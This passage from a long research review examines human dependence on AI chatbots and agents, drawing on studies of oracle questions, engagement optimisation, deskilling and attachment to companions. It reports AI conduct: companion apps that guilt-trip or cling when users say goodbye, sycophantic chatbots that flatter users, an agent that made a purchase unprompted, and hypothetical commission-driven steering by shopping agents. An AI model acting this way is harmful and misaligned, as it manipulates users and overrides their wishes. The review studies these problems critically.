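A chatbot's manner may affect how people question it. Cheng and colleagues applied their method to an earlier three-week trial, in which 1,015 Americans talked to a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them, or one that did neither. Oracle questions made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one, so the increase wasn't specific to flattery. People may ask for a chatbot's opinion more often when it takes a side, whether for or against them. The effect is small, at about one extra oracle question in every hundred messages, and it didn't grow over the three weeks.

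People's beliefs about what they are talking to may matter more. In August 2026 Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a real decision with a partner labeled as either an AI or another participant. The partner was always GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Oracle questions made up 20.0% of messages when the partner was labeled as an AI and 11.1% when it was labeled as another participant. The models had different instructions for the two roles and so behaved differently, which could explain some of the gap. But it is plausible that people ask a machine for verdicts they would hesitate to ask a stranger for.

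### When the software acts

An agent can carry out a decision before its user can refuse it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. Operator bought a dozen with his card for about $31. Sharma and colleagues include actions taken on a person's behalf in their definition of disempowerment, and this purchase would be a very small example of one that doesn't fit the person's wishes.

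Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly documented failures of AI systems, dating from 2016 to 2026, into 12 overlapping types. They also rated each system's autonomy, from low, where a person took part in each step, to high, where the system took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. In 54 of the incidents, someone had become unhealthily dependent on the system, but only five of these were at high autonomy. Such dependence appeared in about 2% of the high-autonomy incidents, compared with 11% of the others.

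Most of the 49 low-autonomy cases involved people who confided in a chatbot or consulted it. One was a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after ten months of growing attachment to a Character.AI companion. According to a lawsuit, the companion encouraged his obsession. One of the five high-autonomy cases was a Tesla driver who had used the car's Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes of his last trip. He had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite 13 warnings, and the car drove under a truck crossing the road.

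The Tesla case shows why the number is so low. The driver's habit had formed over months, but it entered the record only because he crashed. Drivers with the same habit who got home safely don't appear in any incident database. These databases collect events that have a date, a victim and usually a news report, and slow dependence may have none of these. If an agent handles Ines's correspondence well for three years and she gradually loses the ability to write a difficult letter, there is no incident to report. If the agent then deletes her inbox, a journalist may report the deletion, but probably not the three years in which she stopped keeping track of what was in it.

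Two other features of the data lower the number. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so few users had had time to become dependent. Wang and colleagues also point out that the databases don't record how independently a system was working or how many steps it had taken since a person last intervened. The researchers warn that their counts describe the public record and don't measure how common each failure is.

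The five cases therefore provide almost no evidence that agents make people less dependent than chatbots do. The record is more useful on sudden failures. In 60 incidents, 54 of them at high autonomy, people could see that something was going wrong but had no real chance to stop it. This matters for dependence because people who are used to catching a chatbot's mistakes before acting on them may expect to catch an agent's too.

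### Young adults who say they can't decide alone

Dependence that develops slowly is easier to find by asking people about it, even if they misjudge how dependent they are. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) collected written accounts between June and August 2025 from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they felt dependent on it.

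Some of their accounts closely match Altman's description. One participant felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. Others used one for choices about work, health or restaurants. One double-checked things with a chatbot for reassurance, and another felt slightly distressed when chatbots were unavailable. Someone else wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", but recognized that they were perfectly capable of learning new things without it.

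People who knew a heavy user also gave accounts, but these need more caution because an observer who dislikes AI may see an ordinary question as a crisis. One person was alarmed that an acquaintance had asked AI for a daily routine for their children, including bedtimes, though parents have long taken advice on bedtimes from books and grandparents.

The 74 who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but the length of their sessions didn't differ significantly. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for company. On existing questionnaires about AI dependence, they tended to disagree with the statements, many of which are about emotional need or distress at losing access. These questionnaires are designed to detect something more like an addiction, so researchers who rely on them may miss people whose dependence is mainly a feeling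 that they can't choose without AI.

This study doesn't show how many young adults are unable to make decisions alone. The 74 said they felt dependent on AI, many of them for schoolwork or code, and only some described trouble with decisions. Milton and colleagues didn't test anyone's abilities, so participants who said their skills were fading may have been right or may just have lost confidence. It's also unclear whether dependence or self-doubt came first. One of Cheng and colleagues' donors explained that they asked AI what to do because they doubted themselves a great deal. AI could be worsening such a person's doubt or helping them cope with it.

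The most severe cases in the Claude data look less harmless. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked for instructions before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. Roughly a quarter of people with moderate or severe reliance on Claude seemed to have no working support from other people. Taking the chatbot away would not give them a friend to ask, but they might not choose to have an assistant that answers such questions indefinitely.

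### Better or worse by their own lights

To find out whether delegation is good for people by their own standards, researchers would need to know those standards before the AI could change them. People could write down what matters to them in a decision, which way they are leaning and how much they want AI to decide. Researchers would then randomly assign them to get a verdict from an AI, get only questions and options from it, or talk to a friend. The comparison with a friend is important. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites earlier research in which advice from several language models was more sycophantic than advice from ordinary people, so a friend might be more likely than an AI to tell Ines that she is in the wrong.

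Six months or a year later, the researchers could ask people whether they would make the same decision again. Their answers wouldn't be enough, because people tend to defend choices they can't undo, and those who still hold a false belief have no reason to regret acting on it. It would help to also check the facts people relied on and show them what they wrote at the start. Suppose Ines wrote that she wanted to stay near her sister, then took a job 200 miles away on an AI's advice. If she reads her note and can explain why she changed her mind, she probably did so for reasons of her own. If she can't explain it, or says only that the AI seemed sure, that would be a sign of the borrowed judgment that Sharma and colleagues describe.

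Rousse could object that a person who has lost some of her ability to care would be a poor judge of that loss. The researchers could partly answer him by also giving every participant a new decision to make without AI. People who had received verdicts might take longer to decide, worry more, or give less thorough reasons than people who had received only questions. If they did just as well, that would be evidence against the prediction that unused judgment weakens, at least over a year.

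A simpler test compares how much people delegate with how much they want to. Nearly half of Cheng and colleagues' donors used AI more than they wanted to, though a larger and more typical sample might give a very different figure. Someone who hands over her train bookings by choice is getting what she wants, but if she meant to write her own apologies and finds that she has delegated most of them, she is worse off by her own standard, even if every apology was accepted.

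Agents leave a record of what they did, which allows a more direct test. Ines could take fifty messages the agent sent Tomas last year, mix in some she wrote herself, and mark each one she wouldn't have wanted to send. If she marked her own as often as the agent's, it would be hard to argue that the agent had misrepresented her. If she marked many more of the agent's, she would have found a problem that her satisfaction with it had hidden. Tomas could do the same exercise and might mark different messages.

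## Whether companies profit by making people dependent

If Ines is satisfied with her agent but would disown half of its messages, the company that sells it will probably notice only her satisfaction. Companies mostly observe what users do, such as how long they stay, which answers they approve of and whether they renew, and adjust their products to improve those numbers. If the numbers also rise when people use a product more than they want to, a company can profit from dependence without intending to cause it. The oldest evidence comes from recommender systems, which companies tuned this way long before they sold chatbots.

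### Why longer sessions can leave users worse off

An engagement-based recommender system predicts how likely a user is to click on, reply to or keep watching each post or video, and puts the highest-scoring items first. This treats behavior as a guide to what people want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take them away.

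Their model divides the user into two parts. The impulsive part reacts only to the item on the screen, and if that item tempts it, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective part decides whether to open the app at all, but can leave only when the current item doesn't tempt the impulsive part. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective part's preferences as what the user really wants. The outcome depends on four numbers:

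- v is the average value of an item while the reflective part is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective part wants another.
- p is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive part to continue.

An average session contains 1/(1 − q) items that the reflective part wants, followed by p/(1 − p) items that it doesn't. Therefore:

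session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose Ines watches short videos in bed. Each is worth 1.8 to her while she is interested, and the sleep she gives up for it is worth 1. If q is 0.8, she wants five videos on an average night. Making the videos more tempting, without making them any better, has these effects:

| Chance that a video tempts her on (p) | Average videos watched | Net benefit to her |
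|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0 |

If p rises above 0.8, she is better off never opening the app, and in the model she stops using it. The company would see her engagement climb steadily until she quit.

The company could also have reached eight videos a night by making them more interesting. With q at 0.875 and no temptation, Ines would watch eight on average and gain 6.4 instead of 1. Session length is the same in both cases, so the company can't use it to tell whether its videos have become more interesting or more tempting. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to be happy, so the harm can occur without greed. If the more tempting videos are also ones that Ines values more on reflection, a moderate increase in both temptation and value can leave her better off.

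The model assumes that Ines correctly foresees how long she will stay. If she expects to watch six videos every night but always watches ten, she may keep opening an app that makes her worse off, and the company will never get the warning that her leaving would have given.

### Paying people to use social media less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, designed to find out how much of people's app use exceeds what they would choose in advance. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases the desire to use tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen beforehand.

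Researchers tested whether app use was habit-forming by paying a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, this group still used the apps 19 minutes less a day than other participants for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that.

To test self-control, researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. The tool was optional, and most people couldn't immediately override a limit once they reached it. Even so, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Average use across the whole group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks. Someone who already used the apps exactly as much as she wanted would have little reason to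 do that.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes they measured because it includes the habits that overuse builds in the long run, so it depends on their assumptions about how habits grow and fade. The effect also varies widely between people. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put it at less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were all volunteers who took part early in the pandemic, before short videos spread across most platforms, so the estimate for today's users could be quite different.

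If advertisers paid equally for every minute, a company that cured these participants' self-control problems would lose nearly a third of the revenue it earned from them, so companies have a strong reason not to try very hard. The apps may still do people more good than harm. The brief puts the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year for all American users, and cites estimates that individual platforms give Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year.

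People also seem able to predict roughly how much they will use. Participants who had neither the payments nor the limits underestimated their future use by only about 4%, although the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. Most overuse in this experiment therefore came from people who could predict it fairly well and still didn't prevent it.

### What people click on and what they say they want

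*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm picked with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

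The algorithm's picks expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users felt worse about those opponents after reading its picks, and they didn't prefer the political tweets it chose. The result about preference applies only to political tweets, not to everything the algorithm picked.

Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan, but it may have contained more posts that users already agreed with. Asking people what they want would probably fix some of the problems with optimizing for engagement while making others worse.

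A study of X (formerly Twitter) found a similar gap in late 2024. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 Americans about their values and analyzed the posts in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to express values they shared (average correlation 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted tended slightly the other way (−0.15). In a second study, the mismatch persisted for Democrats but not for Republicans.

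Replies may explain part of this. People often reply to a post to argue with it, and Twitter's published code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If Ines tells a stranger that he is wrong about nurses' pay, Twitter could show her more posts like his, and she could argue with those too. Epstein and colleagues haven't yet tested whether this loop causes the mismatch.

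### Systems that change what they measure

A recommender system can also increase engagement by changing what people like. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argued that a system rewarded for clicks may get more of them by making users' preferences more predictable than by satisfying the preferences they already have.

This could happen without anyone planning it. Suppose Ines clicks on 30% of the gardening videos she is offered and 20% of the clips of people shouting at each other, but after being offered 50 of the clips, she acquires a taste for them and clicks on 40%. Over 1,000 recommendations, gardening videos would get 300 clicks. Shouting clips would get 10 from the first 50 recommendations and 380 from the other 950, for a total of 390. A system trained only to get the next click would offer gardening, while one trained to get the most clicks over a year would offer shouting. By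 the end of the year, her clicks would make it look as if she had wanted the shouting all along, and she might say the same in a survey.

The Digital Addiction experiment provides some support for this worry. People who used the apps less for three weeks kept using them less afterward, so the demand a company measures depends partly on past use of its product. But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the recommendations, and it measured how much people used the apps, not whether their tastes changed. A change in taste isn't always a loss, so a researcher would need to know what Ines wanted in January to judge whether she is worse off.

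### From clicks to approval

Companies train chatbots partly on people's approval. Usually, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot to score higher with this predictor. Companies can also train on users' ratings. If people like hearing that they are right, the predictor will score agreement higher, and the chatbot will become more sycophantic without anyone asking for flattery.

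A chatbot has more scope to please a user than a feed does. It can write the most agreeable answer for that particular user, while a feed's recommender system has to choose from what other people have already posted.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models flatter people and whether flattery makes people want to return. They gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behavior. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. According to their 2025 preprint, the tests took place between March and August 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Companies have since replaced all of these models with newer ones.

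The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. This figure slightly overstates how lenient the models are, because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, so a model's answer could only match it or be more lenient.

In the experiment on return visits, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's behavior as justified for a random half of participants and as unjustified for the rest. People who got the flattering version rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. In letters that participants wrote to the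 other person in a conflict, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

The 13% is the difference between a flattering assistant and a scolding one, and hardly any company would sell the scolding one. If Ines described the quarrel with her sister to an assistant that kindly explained her sister's side, she might be as keen to return as if it had flattered her. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval. They also measured intentions to return after a single conversation, while in Kirk and colleagues' trial the extra appeal of warm models faded over a month.

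Still, competition may not do much to correct flattery, because people rarely leave a product over a fault they can't see. Participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, so a company that followed its ratings closely could make its chatbot a worse adviser while believing it was improving it.

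### When the user says goodbye

Some companion apps try to stop people from ending a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then announce that it was leaving. They counted the replies that used emotional pressure. In some, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon or claimed that it would suffer alone. In a few, it acted out grabbing the user by the arm.

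| App | Carried advertising | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The average was 37.4% without Flourish and about 31% with it. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose, and was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. This fits the idea that the pressure comes from the profit motive, but a single app is weak evidence. Advertising explains less than one might expect, because Chai showed ads and still had the lowest rate among the other five.

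We also can't tell from these counts whether anyone designed the replies. A model trained on romantic fiction might play a clinging partner without being told to. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes a 2025 workshop where thirteen researchers sorted the features that make people rely on chatbots emotionally. They placed the pursuit of engagement near the boundary between deliberate design and by-product. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because a company that judges its companion chatbot by session length has little reason to remove clinging replies, even unintended ones.

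De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people talking. In May 2025, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. People who got an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those whose companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 0.2 after an ordinary farewell. The other four tactics kept people chatting for between 42 and 63 seconds.

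Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and the other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Participants didn't stay for enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied, and about three quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, as they would be to a person. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people were staying on impulse when, on reflection, they were ready to leave.

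The delay was short in absolute terms. An extra 82 seconds every night would add up to more than eight hours a year, but only if the tactic worked every time, and most people would presumably stop falling for it. The app also can't use it on people who leave without saying goodbye. Across three sets of real conversations, 12% to 23% contained a goodbye, though the share was higher in longer ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that companions can keep people talking after they decide to leave than that they make anyone dependent.

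### Why a company might prefer short conversations

Unlike a video feed, a chatbot computes a new answer to every message, so a heavy user can cost the company more than he pays. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent. The company loses $5 a month on a user who sends his AI companion 2,500 messages, and makes $15 on one who sends 500. It would make more money if the heavy user got what he needed in half as many messages.

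A flat subscription can still make dependence profitable, even though heavy use reduces the company's profit. If Ines can switch to a rival in an afternoon and does so after ten months, the company makes $150 from her. If she stays for forty months because moving her calendar, contacts and two years of stored memories would take weeks, it makes $600. The most profitable subscriber uses the product sparingly and finds it very hard to leave. Companies can also cap messages or charge heavy users more, and cheaper computing would make even the man's long evenings profitable.

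De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps lose a large share of their users over time, even though their sessions are as long as those of games. A company that depends on renewals therefore has a reason to care what people think of the product after they close it. There is some evidence for this from social media. A 2025 paper by Milli, Carroll and colleagues describes a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that ranking posts partly by users' survey answers can improve retention. The platforms' algorithms still relied mainly on engagement.

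A bad reputation can also cost a company money. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after the public objected to its flattery. Yet many users had grown attached to GPT-4o, and their later protests over losing it put pressure on the company to keep it.

Concern for reputation seems to discourage crude tactics more than effective ones. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed each of 1,137 people one of the six replies to a goodbye and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 74 when the companion grabbed the user's arm, 70 when it begged the user not to go, and 46 for a neutral reply. It was only 43 for the "one more thing" reply, which had held people longest. The neutral reply was curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the others look better. Participants were also reacting to a single imagined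 exchange, and they might feel differently after a month of such replies. But if the results hold up, a company could use its most effective tactic with almost no damage to its reputation.

Courts may be a stronger deterrent. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, according to the policy brief by Allcott and colleagues. Both companies can easily afford one such award, but thousands of similar cases are pending, and a thousand such awards would total $6 billion. Companion apps face lawsuits too. A company that expects to lose in court has a financial reason to drop features it would otherwise keep, though nobody yet knows how often plaintiffs will win.

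### Advertising and sales commissions

A company that earns money from advertising has more reason to lengthen conversations than one that charges a flat fee, since each extra message is another chance to show an ad. It also has a reason to encourage people to confide. If a user mentions that she is sleeping badly, a mattress company would pay more to reach her that evening than to reach an average user. The conversations that make her most attached to a chatbot could therefore also be the most valuable to advertisers.

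A company that runs a shopping agent on commission makes money when the user buys something, not when she has a long conversation. It makes the most when she buys the product with the highest commission. Suppose Ines asks her agent to buy a kettle. One that suits her costs £30 and pays the company a 2% commission, or 60p. Another costs £45, is no better for her and pays 8%, or £3.60. The company makes six times as much if the agent buys the second kettle.

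If Ines compares prices herself, she will notice the cheaper kettle and may stop trusting the agent, but she probably won't notice it if she hasn't compared prices for a year. Commissions thus make overreliance profitable even if she isn't attached to the agent and spends little time using it. A company that measured success by how quickly the agent completed each purchase might even seem unusually respectful of its users.

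Some arrangements weaken this incentive. If every seller paid the same fixed fee per sale, the company would gain nothing by steering Ines toward a particular kettle, though it would still gain if she bought one she didn't need. If she paid for the agent herself and it took no commission, the company would have no direct stake in what she bought. Competition could help too, since a rival company could advertise how much its agent saves users. Reasoning from incentives can't establish how any particular company's agent behaves. But an agent could steer people slightly in many small purchases without anyone complaining.

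### What company data could settle

Companies that run large online services constantly give random groups of users different versions of a product and compare the results. Outsiders can see which version a company released, but they can't usually see what the alternatives would have earned. Four kinds of internal records would answer most of the question:

- Long tests of warmth, flattery, memory or replies to goodbyes, with each group's revenue, running costs and cancellations.
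- Surveys of the same users, before and after, about how much they want to use the product and how much they actually use it.
- The documents behind each release, including which measures managers used to choose a version and to set bonuses.
- For shopping agents, the commission on every product the agent considered, including those it never showed the user.

The surveys are necessary because a feature can raise revenue simply by being good. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish between features that make people want to allow themselves more use in future and features that make them want to restrict it. A company could find out which kind a feature is by asking users, at a calm moment, whether they want it switched on for the next month.

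Suppose a company gives 100,000 people a companion that tries to keep them talking when they say goodbye, and another 100,000 a companion that lets them leave. If the first version earns $2 more per person over the year, and more of its users say they would rather have had the other one, the company profits by keeping people longer than they want. If managers saw both results and released the first version anyway, they did so knowingly. If that version earns less because people cancel, market pressure is enough to protect users. Showing that the most dependent users bring in the most money would not be enough to show that the company profits by making people dependent, because people who benefit greatly from a product also have good reason to pay for it and would miss it if it disappeared.

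The test would have to last long enough for habits to form and for people to get tired of the product. A companion that keeps prolonging conversations looks successful after one evening, and it might take a year of cancellations to show otherwise.

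## Whether people can stop relying on AI

A person can cancel an AI subscription in a minute, but she may then find that she can't do the work herself or misses the AI too much to stay away. If Ines's agent shut down tomorrow, she might write to Tomas as well as ever but miss her evening talks with it for months.

Mill expected unused abilities to weaken, and researchers have looked for this effect in doctors, school students and drivers. Most of the evidence on emotional loss comes from cases where a company changed or withdrew a chatbot that people were attached to.

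### Doctors who found fewer growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The clinics switched the tool on or off by date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

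*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared days without AI after the tool arrived with the three months before. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

A heavier workload that winter could explain part of the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the free time to see people on their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, as would happen if those starting rates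 had been high partly by luck. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but its true size could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

Nobody checked whether the doctors recovered, because the data end in March 2022, when the clinics were still using AI. It's also unclear whether they had lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such a tool become less motivated and focused when they work without it. If so, a doctor might recover the next morning if someone showed her the figures. She would need retraining if she had instead forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like. Three months seems too short to forget something practiced for decades, so if AI did cause the drop, reduced attention is the more likely explanation.

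The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal about the same kind of tool. Doctors could plausibly learn from the software, because when it marks a growth they overlooked, it also shows them what to look for next time.

### Students who never learned the method

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) gives firmer evidence about cause because it reports an experiment in school mathematics that assigned AI at random. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They were in about fifty classrooms and had four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practiced with only their books and notes. Others used GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running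 GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which ran the same model but gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

Both GPT Base and GPT Tutor helped students during practice. The Stanford summary *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse in the exam than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base to get through the practice problems without learning how to solve them.

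These students had never acquired the skill, so stopping could be harder for them than for the Polish doctors, who had decades of unaided work to fall back on. The exam came in the same session as the practice, so it doesn't show whether the students caught up later by revising. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so students have less reason to check the working.

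FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning, but cautions that no single study settles how much harm this does.

### Drivers who follow the satnav

Satellite navigation has been common long enough for researchers to study years of use. In 2020 the neuroscientists Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported testing how well 50 regular drivers could find their way around virtual environments without help. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory. Thirteen of the drivers returned three years later, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used GPS most in the meantime.

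People with a poor sense of direction might use GPS more. The heavier users didn't rate their sense of direction as worse, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but people can misjudge this ability. Thirteen drivers are also too few to establish a long-term effect. Nobody asked them to give up GPS for a few months, so we don't know whether their memory for routes would have improved.

### If the tool stays available

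The loss would hardly matter to most drivers, because a phone with a map is nearly always within reach and a wrong turn usually adds a few minutes to the trip.

In the more serious case of colonoscopy, a rough calculation suggests that occasional breakdowns would not cancel the benefit of using AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If AI raised the Polish doctors' rate from 28.4% to 36.5%, while their rate without it fell to 22.4%, they would find adenomas in more patients overall than before they used AI, as long as they had it for at least 43% of examinations.

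In the Polish clinics, however, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The difference could be due to chance, and the disruption of that winter affected both periods. But if the difference is real, using AI doesn't make up for the skill the doctors lost. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit, because the doctors who worked without it for comparison may already have become less skilled from using it on other days.

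A skill can also be worth keeping because it helps people catch the tool's mistakes. A nurse who can no longer judge how ill a patient is may miss the AI's mistake, whereas a driver who has lost her sense of direction will still see that the road ahead is closed.

### Replika in February 2023

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's maker responded by removing erotic role play, a feature for paying subscribers, in every country. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

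De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. The total number of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of all posts to 0.65%. Nothing similar happened in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update, so this update almost certainly caused the increases.

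It's less clear how much of the outcry was grief. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had labeled as sad. Sixty linked sadness to changes in a companion, and 40 described losing the companion altogether. Some other posts were probably closer to customer complaints, since the number mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

The share of negative posts was above its old level on most days until the data end, nearly a month later. On March 24, Replika let people who had signed up before February 1 return to the earlier version. The data end before then, so they can't show whether getting the old companion back ended the distress.

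De Freitas and colleagues tested that remedy in a separate experiment, in which 320 users of AI companions imagined an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold put their expected mourning at 51 on a 100-point scale. The rating was 39 if they could also go back to the old version, and 8 if the update changed nothing. In another experiment, users imagined an improved companion that could talk to thousands more people and was in love with over 600 of them. They rated the new version as more capable, but still put their expected mourning at 40. These were predictions about an imagined event, but they suggest that users care more about the relationship than about the quality of the software.

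### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

Many people mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, even though the company hadn't sold the older model as a companion. OpenAI restored it for paying customers after protests, but later scheduled its final shutdown for February 13, 2026, The Decoder reported.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025 with the hashtag #Keep4o, which people used to protest the loss of GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment, such as affection for the model or grief at losing it. About 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice a huge blow. The posts came from just 381 accounts in the protest, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's hundreds of millions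 of other users.

In September 2026, Boles described in the Harvard Gazette a study by De Freitas and colleagues that compared the two episodes using 54,861 Reddit posts. In the 30 days after each change, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in those about ChatGPT. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health. These mentions are not diagnoses. De Freitas suspects that people who post are more extreme than the average user, perhaps because they have fewer friends offline, but that the apps' design also contributes.

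The larger reaction to Replika's change fits the app's focus on intimacy. But OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 beforehand, while Replika's users had no warning, so the difference could be due to intimacy, surprise or both.

Some users try to keep a companion going after its model changes. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who write instructions to restore their companion's old behavior or move it to another company's AI. The study draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. Lai found few such moves in the #Keep4o posts. Many protesters thought their companion existed only in GPT-4o. One wrote of a companion called Rui that without the model "he's not Rui".

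Moving a companion to another provider can soften the loss, but someone who does this still relies on AI. Both sets of posts about ChatGPT date from 2025, when OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back, so they don't show how people coped after OpenAI retired it for good.

### When the company fails

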